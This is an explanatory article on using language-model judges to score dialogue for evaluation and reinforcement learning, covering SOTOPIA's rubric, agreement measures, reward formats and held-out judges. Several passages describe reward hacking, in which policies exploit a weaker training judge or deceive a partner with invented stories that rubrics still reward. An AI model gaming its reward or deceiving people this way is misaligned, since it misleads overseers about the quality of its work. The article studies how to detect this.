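# Language-model judges of dialogue: how reliable their scores are for evaluation and training, and what a cheaper training judge changes

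## What a language-model judge is and the two jobs it does

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores text against written instructions. Given a finished conversation and a description of what counts as doing well, it returns a number, usually with a short justification. Researchers use judges for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a negotiation went well, because a program can't check the answer as it can check a sum or test code. They use the scores to compare dialogue systems and to train them.

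A team training an agent to negotiate might need scores for tens of thousands of practice conversations, and paying people to provide them would be expensive. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a simulated environment in which characters with private goals talk to each other, and hired crowd workers to rate some of the conversations. Only 43 of 235 workers passed the qualifying test. Two raters scored each conversation, each taking 10 to 15 minutes at $12.40 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would take 3,300 to 5,000 hours of work and cost roughly $41,000 to $62,000. The team would have to pay again whenever the agent changed and produced new conversations.

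A strong language model is faster, but the cost of its calls adds up. One way to spend less is to have a cheaper judge score the training conversations and use the expensive judge only for the final evaluation. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this, with GPT-3.5 as the cheaper judge and GPT-4 as the expensive one. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on which errors the cheaper judge makes and how they affect training.

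### One negotiation and its score

In an invented example, a seller lists a used bicycle at $200. The buyer's private goal is to pay no more than $150, and the seller's is to get at least $140. The buyer offers $120 and points to the worn chain. The seller mentions the new tyres and comes down to $170. The buyer offers to pay $145 and collect the bicycle that evening, and the seller accepts.

This exchange, from the opening scenario to the last turn, is one *episode*. The buyer is the model in training. Researchers call it the *policy*, a rule that chooses the next utterance given the scenario and the conversation so far. The judge receives the transcript, the goals and a *rubric*, which contains the written instructions and scales for scoring. With some rubrics, the judge gives a number for each of several *dimensions*, such as goal completion from 0 to 10. The SOTOPIA rubric has seven dimensions.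 Our buyer might get a 9 for goal completion. The *reward* is the number that training finally uses.

Other rubrics are checklists of yes-or-no *criteria*, each with a weight. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual way to turn the verdicts into a reward, which is to add up the weights of the criteria the judge marks as true and divide by the sum of all positive weights. The bicycle rubric might give 5 points for paying $150 or less, 3 for giving a reason with each offer and 2 for staying polite. The buyer above would earn 10 out of 10, a reward of 1. A polite buyer who gives a reason with each offer but pays $165 would earn a reward of 0.5. A criterion for a fault can have a negative weight, which takes points off.

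### How the score trains the policy

Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to change the policy. The 2026 training studies discussed here all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes a group of several attempts at the same task, and the judge scores each one. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four bicycle episodes score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the buyer's utterances in the episode that scored 8 more probable and those in the one that scored 4 less probable. Then the policy produces new episodes and the cycle repeats. If the judge gives all four episodes a 6, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

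The training cycle requires many judgments. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a single run could require grading more than a million responses. When the judge was a model that reasons at length before scoring, they gave it as many machines as the policy training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that cost is part of the reason weak judges remain a common choice.

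The team wants a buyer that negotiates well, but training maximises the judge's score, which is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for that aim. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stays the same or falls. For example, a buyer might give in at $165 but end by saying that this was exactly the price it had hoped for. If the judge accepts that claim without checking it against the rest of the dialogue and gives an 8, training makes such closing lines more common. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

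To detect this, researchers separate the *training judge*, whose scores serve as the reward, from a *held-out judge*, usually a stronger model, which scores the trained policy but is not used to train it. If the training judge's scores rise while the held-out judge's scores stall or drop, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three models from different companies as the held-out judge, and treat it as a stronger reference, "not ground truth". This caution is warranted because a held-out judge may miss the same faults as the training judge, and if both use the same rubric, neither will penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Under the bicycle checklist, for example, a buyer who invents a sick child to get a discount could earn full marks from both judges.

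### Ranking systems and rewarding a policy

A judge used as an *evaluator* must rank finished systems correctly. It can misjudge many individual conversations and still succeed if its errors do not favour one system over another, because such errors cancel out in the average. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 as judge gave average goal-completion scores of 7.62 to GPT-4, 6.45 to GPT-3.5, 5.38 to Llama-2-70b-chat and 4.10 to MPT-30b-chat. Adjacent scores differ by more than a point, so small random errors would not change the ranking. A judge might favour its own model's style, but Zhou and colleagues report that human ratings showed a similar trend.

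Scoring dialogues reliably is harder when the scores are used as a *reward*, because training shifts the policy's output towards whatever the judge scores highly. Suppose a judge overrates one episode in a hundred by four points. In an evaluation, that error raises the system's average by 0.04, too little to notice. In training, the overrated episodes have large advantages, so each new batch contains more of them. The judge has to stay correct on dialogues that the policy produces *because* they score well, and these may be unlike any in the sample researchers first used to check it.

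SOTOPIA checked GPT-4 as a judge for evaluation and suggested its use in training as future work. Li and colleagues took up that suggestion in an experiment a year later.

### Measures of agreement

Before relying on a judge, researchers usually compare its scores with those of people or of a stronger judge. Five measures of agreement are common in this literature, and they can lead to very different conclusions from the same data.

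Suppose human raters give three bicycle episodes 3, 5 and 7 for goal completion, and a judge gives them 5, 7 and 9. *Percentage agreement*, the share of items that both score the same, is zero. *Pearson correlation* (r), which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, is a perfect 1. The correlation is unaffected by the judge's *leniency*, its tendency to score higher than people do.

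*Krippendorff's alpha* does reflect it. Alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the episodes at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference. In the example, D_o is 4 and D_e is 8.8, so alpha is about 0.55. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives Krippendorff's interpretation, in which 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

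The two *kappa* statistics suit categories, such as the yes-or-no verdicts of a checklist. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and divide by the largest value that difference could take: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). *Cohen's kappa* estimates p_e from how often each rater uses each category. *Randolph's kappa*, also called free-marginal kappa, assumes that a guessing rater would use all k categories equally, so p_e is 1/k.

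The choice between Cohen's kappa and Randolph's matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose two judges check 100 dialogues for insults. Both flag the same 2 dialogues, both find no insults in 92, and each flags 3 that the other does not. They agree 94% of the time, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.37, while Randolph's is 0.88. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe this as the kappa paradox in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, and warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms. The popular verbal labels, which call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", also require caution. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses them, acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary.

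| Measure | A high value means | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Near 100%: the raters almost always give the same score | Near 0%: they almost never do |
| Pearson correlation | Near 1: the scores rise and fall together, though one rater may be more lenient throughout | Near 0: no straight-line relation |
| Cohen's kappa | Near 1: far more agreement than the raters' own habits would produce by chance | Near 0: no better than chance, or one category is very rare |
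| Randolph's kappa | Near 1: far more agreement than even guessing would produce | Near 0: no better than even guessing |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 or more: reliable scores | Below 0.67: poor; at 0, no better than chance |

The level of agreement among SOTOPIA's human raters depends greatly on how agreement is defined. With the 11-point scales merged into five bins, their Randolph's kappa was 0.503, which implies that they chose the same bin about 60% of the time. SOTOPIA also reports pairwise agreement of 84.85% for the same annotations, which presumably gives credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

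### Agreement does not carry over from one job to the other

A judge's scores can correlate fairly well with reference labels overall and still be little help in choosing between answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated with the reference labels at r = 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scored response to each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect choice would give.

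The reason is that some prompts draw better answers than others from every system, and the judge and the reference labels largely agree on which prompts those are. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. The judge also used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100, so it tied two thirds of the pairs it should have told apart. Landesberg notes that the overall correlation can still be the appropriate figure for ranking models over many prompts. He did not train anything, but GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, so training with it would depend on how well the judge separates those attempts.

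Training experiments lead to the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and reached an alpha of 0.88 on fixed test examples, well within the satisfactory range. Policies trained on this judge, and on smaller ones of the same type, still showed severe reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while the stronger judge's scores fell. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring had a slightly lower alpha, 0.86, yet its policies also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, they found that the text fooled the stronger judge without giving better answers.

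Zhang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was less accurate when it rated each criterion from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false, yet the ratings trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more score differences to learn from. Several of these gains are no larger than the spread between repeated runs, so the result supports the claim that a judge's usefulness for training depends on more than its accuracy more strongly than it supports the claim that ratings are the better format.

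### Which models act as judges

The founding studies used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. In 2023 GPT-4 was almost the only option, because the other models tried in SOTOPIA's pilot could not provide a meaningful evaluation. Both GPT models are now several generations old, and the studies from 2026 use newer models, many of them small or openly downloadable.

| Study | What the policy writes | Training judge | Held-out judge |
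|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated social dialogues | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Responses to general instructions | Fine-tuned Qwen3 models, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b; GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical and scientific answers | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Medical and scientific answers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |

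The three 2026 studies in the table have better controls than the 2024 experiment, but their policies write single responses. A judge of dialogue must also track who conceded what over many turns and score one speaker's conduct when the outcome depends partly on the other's. The studies' findings about weak and strong judges therefore apply to dialogue only by analogy.

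## How a finished dialogue becomes seven scores and one reward

In SOTOPIA, the judge scores a dialogue after it ends, which happens when one character leaves or the two reach the limit of 20 turns. The judge is given the scenario, both characters' profiles and private goals, and the full transcript, including gestures and physical actions. This is more information than either speaker had. In a negotiation, for example, it includes the seller's target price, which is hidden from the buyer.

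For each character and each dimension, the judge writes its reasoning and then gives an integer, so a dialogue between two characters produces fourteen scores. Zhou and colleagues ran the characters at temperature 1, which varies what they say. They ran the judge at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, so judging the same transcript again should give the same scores, including any mistakes.

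### Seven questions and their scales

The instructions for human annotators in *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) include a complete set of scores and reasons for one character. A judge's output has the same form. In the episode, Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy with him. He makes his case, offers to buy Noah a bubble tea, and gets his way.

| Dimension | Question for the judge | Range | Donovan's score |
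|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far did the character achieve its private goal? | 0 to 10 | 9: Noah agrees to the comedy |
| Believability | Did it behave naturally and in keeping with its profile? | 0 to 10 | 9: he adapts his argument to Noah's replies |
| Knowledge | Did it gain information that was new and important to it? | 0 to 10 | 2: he learns nothing new |
| Relationship | Did its relationship with the other character, or its social standing, improve or suffer? | −5 to 5 | 3: the friendship seems stronger |
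| Financial and material benefits | Did it gain or lose money, goods or long-term prospects? | −5 to 5 | −1: he offers to pay for the tea |
| Secrets | Did it reveal anything it wanted to keep private? | −10 to 0 | 0: he never mentions the classified files he put online |
| Social rules | Did it break a moral rule or a law? | −10 to 0 | 0: he breaks none |

A score of zero is the worst result for goal completion, means no change for relationship and money, and is the best result for secrets and social rules. Zhou and colleagues gave secrets and social rules no positive scores because they regard discretion and lawful behaviour as a baseline, so a character can lose points for lying but can't earn any for honesty.

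The rubric leaves the judge a lot of discretion between the end points. Donovan gets a 2 for knowledge, although the written reason is that he learned nothing. SOTOPIA's human raters had instructions to give a 0 in that case. They also saw sample ratings with comments. In those samples, a 5 for relationship means something like strangers becoming best friends, and merely reaching an agreement deserves a 0 or 1. A pizza is worth one point of material benefit, and a −10 for social rules means a felony. The GPT-4 prompt that Zhou and colleagues print has the questions and the ranges but none of these samples.

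Even when the goal is a price, no fixed rule converts the result into points. Some of SOTOPIA's scenarios come from CraigslistBargains, a dataset of haggling over second-hand goods. In these scenarios, each side has a target price, with a bonus for beating it and a penalty for missing it by a wide margin. The judge decides how large the bonus or penalty is. Two judges could agree that the bicycle buyer paid $165 against a target of $150, yet one could give a 3 for goal completion and the other a 6.

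Papers report two different ranges for financial benefits. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) and *ALSO* (2026) keep the original −5 to 5. The range is 0 to 10 in *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), and the appendix to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). These three papers refer readers to the original paper for the judge's prompt, which uses −5 to 5, so the 0 to 10 range is probably an error in the description. If someone did judge on a scale from 0 to 10, the scores couldn't record a loss, such as the price of Donovan's tea.

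### From seven scores to one

SOTOPIA's overall score is the plain average of the seven scores. Donovan's scores add up to 22, so his overall score is 3.14. Four of the scales have a maximum of 5 or 0, so the highest possible overall score is 40/7, or 5.71. The lowest is −30/7, or −4.29.

The same arithmetic applies to the averages that Zhou and colleagues published for whole systems. The seven averages for characters played by GPT-4 add up to 23.17, which gives an overall score of 3.31. For MPT-30b-chat, the weakest of the four models tested, they add up to 13.08, which gives an overall score of 1.87.

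| Dimension | GPT-4 | MPT-30b-chat | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 4.10 | 3.52 | 35% |
| Believability | 9.28 | 6.17 | 3.11 | 31% |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 2.11 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 5% |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Secrets | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1% |
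| Sum | 23.17 | 13.08 | 10.09 | |

Goal completion and believability account for about 66% of the gap, while secrets and social rules account for almost none. Every dimension has a weight of one seventh, but a dimension affects a comparison only as far as its scores differ, and the four models' averages for secrets all lie between −0.07 and −0.14. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA*, which follows characters through long series of episodes, found little variance in any dimension except believability and goal completion, and concentrates on those two.

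The effective weights also depend on which systems are compared. Between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, goal completion accounts for 44% of the gap and relationship for 27%. Believability accounts for only 5%, because both models average above 9 on it.

In GRPO training, a score affects the policy only if it varies among attempts at the same scenario. If every attempt gets a 9 for believability, that dimension adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. The policy then gets no signal about believability, even if the researchers consider it important.

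A plain average also lets a gain on one dimension offset a fault on another. Suppose an honest bicycle buyer gets a 6 for goal completion and a 0 for social rules. In another attempt, the buyer invents a sick child, gets a better price, and receives a 9 and a −2. If the other five scores are equal, the lie raises the overall score by a seventh of a point, and training reinforces it. The lie would be a net loss only if the judge gave it a −4 or lower for social rules, and the judge may well score it higher, because a −10 on that scale means a felony.

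Rescaling each dimension by its range doesn't solve this. *ALSO* lists each raw score with the minimum and maximum of its scale, which is enough to map every score onto 0 to 1. But all seven of SOTOPIA's scales are ten points wide, so the mapping divides every difference by ten and leaves the relative weights unchanged. Dividing by the *observed* spread would change the weights, but scores for secrets hardly vary, so one small leak could then outweigh a failed negotiation.

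Researchers also have to decide whose scores to average. *SOTOPIA-Ω* defines the overall score as an average over both characters. This is a reasonable measure of how well a conversation went, but if we used it to train our buyer, it would also reward the buyer for the seller's success, and so favour a price somewhere between the two targets.

### Describing the scales in more detail

If the judge has too much freedom between the end points of a scale, an obvious remedy is to describe the points in between. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 by adding a description for each band of each scale. For example, relationship scores from −5 to −3 now meant a significant decline, with growing conflict, misunderstanding or detachment.

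The descriptions did not help. Correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.71 for goal completion and 0.33 for knowledge, and rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 for relationship. It fell from 0.62 to 0.57 for financial benefits, from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability, from 0.22 to 0.03 for secrets, and from 0.33 to −0.59 for social rules.

Zhou and colleagues call the overall effect slightly negative, which is fair for most dimensions but not for social rules. A correlation of −0.59 would mean that the judge tended to give higher scores where people gave lower ones. GPT-4 nearly always gives a 0 for social rules, so a few episodes may have produced most of that change.

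This result comes from one prompt and one model from 2023, and more detail can help when it concerns the task. Liu and colleagues had their stronger judge write a separate rubric for each request and gave the rubrics to an untuned Qwen3-14B judge. This raised its agreement with the stronger judge from an alpha of 0.42 to 0.61. Some of that gain is unsurprising because the same model supplied both the rubrics and the reference scores. After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller judge, the rubrics added only about 0.02.

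### Using the judge's probabilities

One way to get finer scores, and so fewer ties, is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score before it outputs one. Liu and colleagues took the expected score as the reward:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is a possible score and p(x) is its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid scores add up to 1.

Suppose that for one bicycle episode the judge assigns probabilities of 0.45 to a score of 6, 0.40 to a 7 and 0.15 to an 8. For another episode it assigns 0.35 to a 5, 0.60 to a 6 and 0.05 to a 7. At temperature 0 the judge would output a 6 both times, but the expected scores are 6.7 and 5.7, so the policy can learn from the difference.

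This takes no extra judge calls, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It is easiest when each score is a single token, which suits Liu and colleagues' scale from 0 to 9. SOTOPIA also uses 10 and negative numbers, which some models split into two tokens.

The finer score is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. If the judge puts more probability on a 7 because the buyer sounds confident, the expected score passes that preference on to the policy, even when the integer score would not have changed. When a judge reasons before scoring, the probabilities reflect only the doubt that remains after one line of reasoning, and another run might reason differently.

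### Choosing between two dialogues

The judge can also read two attempts at the same scenario and say which is better. This avoids the question of what separates a 6 from a 7. To turn the choices into rewards, Liu and colleagues compared every response in a group with every other and used its share of wins:

reward = number of wins / (G − 1)

where G is the number of attempts in the group. With four bicycle episodes and a consistent judge, the best one wins all three of its comparisons and the others win two, one and none. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

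These rewards would be the same whether the best buyer saved $5 or $50 more than the next, because every win counts the same regardless of margin. They also average one half in every group, so the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. A group of eight attempts contains 28 pairs, and a group of 16 contains 120. Judges often favour a text because of its position, and correcting for that by asking about each pair in both orders takes 56 calls for eight attempts, compared with 8 for separate scores. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they kept these experiments small. With dialogues, each call would also have to include two full transcripts.

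### Weighted yes-or-no criteria

The simple checklist formula in the previous section, which divides by the positive weights alone, can produce a negative reward when the checklist includes faults. Mahmoud and colleagues use a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

In this formula, w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as true and 0 if not. The first sum covers the criteria with positive weights, and the second covers the faults, which earn points when they are absent.

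The bicycle checklist gives 5 points for the price, 3 for giving reasons and 2 for politeness. Suppose we add a fault worth −5 for inventing a story to get a discount. An honest buyer who meets all three positive criteria then gets 15 out of 15, a reward of 1. A buyer who meets all three but invents a sick child to get a discount gets 10 out of 15, or 0.67. An honest buyer who meets none of them still gets 5 out of 15, or 0.33, for not lying.

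Under the simpler formula, these three buyers would get 1, 0.5 and 0. For any given checklist, one formula is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. Shifting and rescaling the rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so both formulas train the policy in the same way unless the rewards are clipped. The choice of formula does affect averages over scenarios with different checklists.

The people who write a checklist decide how much a lie lowers the score, whereas with SOTOPIA's rubric the judge decides that each time it scores a dialogue. However, a criterion that every attempt meets has no effect on training, whatever its weight, because scores on it don't vary.

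A judge can return all its verdicts on an episode in one call. Checking each criterion separately costs more, and using a panel of judges multiplies the cost. Mahmoud and colleagues' test for reward hacking needs three calls to frontier models for every combination of criterion and prompt. They used 300 prompts in each subject. If each prompt had ten criteria, testing the policy once in one subject would take 9,000 calls.

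### A score for each utterance

All the formats so far give one reward for a whole episode. Every utterance in a successful dialogue then gets the same credit, including the ones that nearly ruined it. Yu and colleagues divide up the credit after the dialogue has ended. First, a judge scores the episode as usual. Then GPT-4o reads the full transcript and rates how much each of one character's utterances mattered for one dimension, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a decisive one. The researchers convert this rating to a fraction between 0 and 1, written A, and multiply it by the episode's score G:

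r = G · A

Suppose the bicycle buyer got a 9 for goal completion. Pointing out the worn chain is rated 2, offering $145 with collection that evening is rated 3, and a closing thank-you is rated 0. The three utterances then get 6, 9 and 0. Yu and colleagues also tried splitting the score among the utterances, which means a second good argument reduces the credit for the first. Here the shares would be 3.6, 5.4 and 0.

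If the episode gets a 0 for goal completion, the multiplication gives every utterance a 0 too, even an excellent offer that a stubborn seller turned down.

GPT-4o rates one dimension at a time. The researchers rescale the utterance rewards in each dimension so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then average goal completion, relationship and knowledge equally to get the final reward. This equal weighting beat the unequal ones they tried. The average leaves out secrets and social rules, so the buyer's invented child would lower the reward only if it lowered one of the three included scores.

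These ratings depend on what happens later in the dialogue, which doesn't exist yet when the policy generates its next utterance. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a separate reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict an utterance's reward from the conversation up to that point. This model supplies the scores during reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues score each reply without waiting for the dialogue to end. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rates goal completion from 0 to 10 before and after the reply. They divide any gain by the largest gain still possible, and any loss by the largest possible loss. They then map the result onto a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no change. Moving from 4 to 7 or from 8 to 9 achieves half the possible gain, so both score 0.75. Small gains late in a dialogue, when little remains to be gained, can therefore still score highly. But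 the scaling also magnifies the judge's errors there, so a one-point error in a gain matters three times as much starting from 8 as from 4.

Wang and colleagues then multiply this number by a factor for length, because early versions of their policy wrote longer and longer replies without negotiating any better. With their settings, a reply 75 tokens over the 250-token target gets a reward of zero, whatever the judge's score.

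### What each format costs

The table assumes a group of eight attempts and, for the checklist, ten criteria.

| Format | Judge calls | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Integer for each dimension | 8 | Nothing |
| Expected score | 8 | Access to token probabilities |
| Pairwise choice | 28, or 56 with both orders | Room for two transcripts in each call |
| Weighted criteria | 8 if judged together, 80 if judged separately | A checklist for each scenario |
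| Goal score before and after a reply | 9 for eight alternative replies at one turn | A further 9 for every other turn scored |
| Importance of each utterance | 32 for one character on three dimensions | A reward model trained on the results |

The 32 calls in the last row are one call per episode for the overall scores and three for the importance ratings. Unlike the other calls, they all take place before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues trained their reward model in about five hours on four A100 processors, and after that no reward required a call to GPT-4o. But the reward model learned from dialogues that GPT-4o held with itself. Their procedure does not label the dialogues that the policy produces as it changes, so an error in the reward model persists throughout training.

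## How well judges' scores match human ratings

The main evidence that a language model can score social dialogue comes from a 2023 comparison by Zhou and colleagues. They had people and GPT-4 score the same episodes using the same written questions, and measured how closely the scores matched. Later papers that use other models as judges still cite this comparison.

### The SOTOPIA human study

The paper's main text describes a random sample of 200 episodes, but the appendix lists 222, with 180 between two models and 42 in which a person played at least one character. Two workers scored both characters in each episode and gave a reason for each score, without knowing whether a person or a model played them. The human score is the average of the two workers' ratings.

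Workers qualified by rating a sample episode much as the researchers had. After each batch, the team inspected the quarter of the ratings with the lowest agreement, and had an episode rated again if the workers' reasons didn't follow the guidelines. These checks probably made the human scores more consistent than an ordinary crowd's, and closer to the researchers' own reading of the rubric.

The table gives the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human scores. The last column shows how well the human raters agreed with each other, measured by Randolph's kappa with the scales merged into five bins.

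| Dimension | GPT-4 and people, characters played by models | GPT-4 and people, characters played by people | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | none | 0.95 |

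GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores on goal completion, which means they account for about half of the variation in the human scores. On knowledge the correlation was 0.33, so GPT-4's scores account for about a tenth of the variation. GPT-4 was therefore a fair substitute for human raters on goal completion but a poor one on knowledge. It still did far better than Llama-2, whose correlations in a pilot were only 0.24 for goal completion and 0.05 for knowledge.

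When people played the characters, the correlation fell for money, relationship, believability and knowledge, but not for goal completion. Zhou and colleagues say it fell on every dimension except goal completion, but their figures show that it rose for social rules. These results are rough because they cover at most 84 characters. People also played only the 20 scenarios that were hardest for GPT-4, which may partly explain the drop.

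A correlation could not be calculated for secrets because it needs scores that vary, and GPT-4 must have given all the people 0. Their average was exactly 0, which is the highest possible score. The human raters gave people who played with other people an average of −0.50, so they saw leaks that GPT-4 missed.

### How disagreement between raters limits any judge

If one worker gives the bicycle buyer a 5 for goal completion and another gives a 9, the human score is their average, 7. A different pair of workers might have averaged 5.5 or 8. Part of every human score depends on which workers gave it, and even an ideal judge can't predict that part.

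Psychologists have a standard formula for the resulting limit. If two individual raters correlate at ρ, the reliability of their average is

R = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

and the highest correlation that a judge can expect with that average is √R. With ρ at 0.5, R is 0.67 and the limit is 0.82. With ρ at 0.3, the limit is 0.68, and a judge that reaches 0.45 looks much better than it would against a limit of 1. A judge could beat the limit only by luck or by sharing the raters' mistakes.

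Zhou and colleagues report kappa but not ρ, so the limits for SOTOPIA's dimensions are unknown. The overall kappa of 0.503, which they call moderate, is the plain average of the seven values in the table and obscures large differences between them. Secrets, social rules and money average 0.80, while the other four dimensions average only 0.28. The raters agreed best on dimensions where most characters score at or near 0, and much less on those that separate one system from another.

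The appendix also gives a percentage agreement for each dimension, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the kappas. The kappa of 0.16 for relationship implies that raters chose the same bin about a third of the time, yet the reported agreement is 94.9%. Secrets has a reported agreement of 76.6%, although its kappa of 0.95 implies 96%. Giving credit for near misses could explain the high percentage for relationship, but it should have raised the one for secrets too. The paper doesn't explain how the percentages were calculated, so the values for individual dimensions are less reliable than the general finding that raters often disagreed.

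### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has far more human ratings. A physician reads a conversation and a model's response, then marks whether the response meets one criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

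Exactly two physicians rated about 94% of the cases. When they disagreed, any verdict by the judge would contradict one of them, so even the best possible judge could match only about 89% of the individual physicians' verdicts.

HealthBench measures agreement with *macro F1*. For each of the two verdicts, met and not met, the F1 score is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the cases in which the judge correctly gives that verdict, FP those in which it gives the verdict wrongly, and FN those in which it should have given it but didn't. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores. As *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, points out, this measure is less sensitive than plain agreement to an imbalance between the verdicts. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Its macro F1 would be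 only 0.44.

Good judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, at least on single yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, scored 0.709 against physicians, who scored 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. On the same cases, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, and 0.672 for the physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation that used only 52 of the conversations, found that physicians scored higher than the graders, at 0.728 compared with 0.667 to 0.674. Mahmoud and colleagues' held-out panel of three frontier models scored 0.794 to 0.813 against people who graded medical and scientific answers.

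A language-model judge may not judge as well as an expert even if its macro F1 is the same. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians, such as one being stricter than another, explain only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts. The criterion explains 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case. Physicians' errors may therefore be scattered, while a single model may make the same error on every response of a certain kind. A policy can learn to exploit only the repeated error.

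The physicians' disagreements also had a partly avoidable cause. They split on 28.0% of the cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of the cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the medical question itself was uncertain. A similar problem would arise in our negotiation if the scenario didn't say whether free delivery counts towards the buyer's target price. Raters would have to guess, and adding that information might help more than finding better raters. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

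### Leniency

When GPT-4 disagreed with people in SOTOPIA, it usually gave the higher score. The overall scores show by how much.

| Who played the character | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.81 | 3.31 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.18 | 2.93 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 1.48 | 2.52 | 1.04 |

The GPT-4 judge and the human raters ranked the systems in the same order, but the judge's scores were most inflated for the weakest system, Llama-2. Llama-2 scored 1.33 points below GPT-4 in the human ratings and only 0.79 below in the judge's. About half of the extra inflation in Llama-2's score came from believability, which the judge rated at 8.10 and people at 4.28. Relationship scores hardly differed between the judge and the raters.

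The two columns cover different sets of episodes. GPT-4's averages include every episode between models, while people rated only a sample and left out MPT-30b-chat, the weakest model. A weak partner tends to lower the other character's scores. If the episodes people rated also excluded MPT-30b-chat as a partner, GPT-4 is probably more lenient than the table shows.

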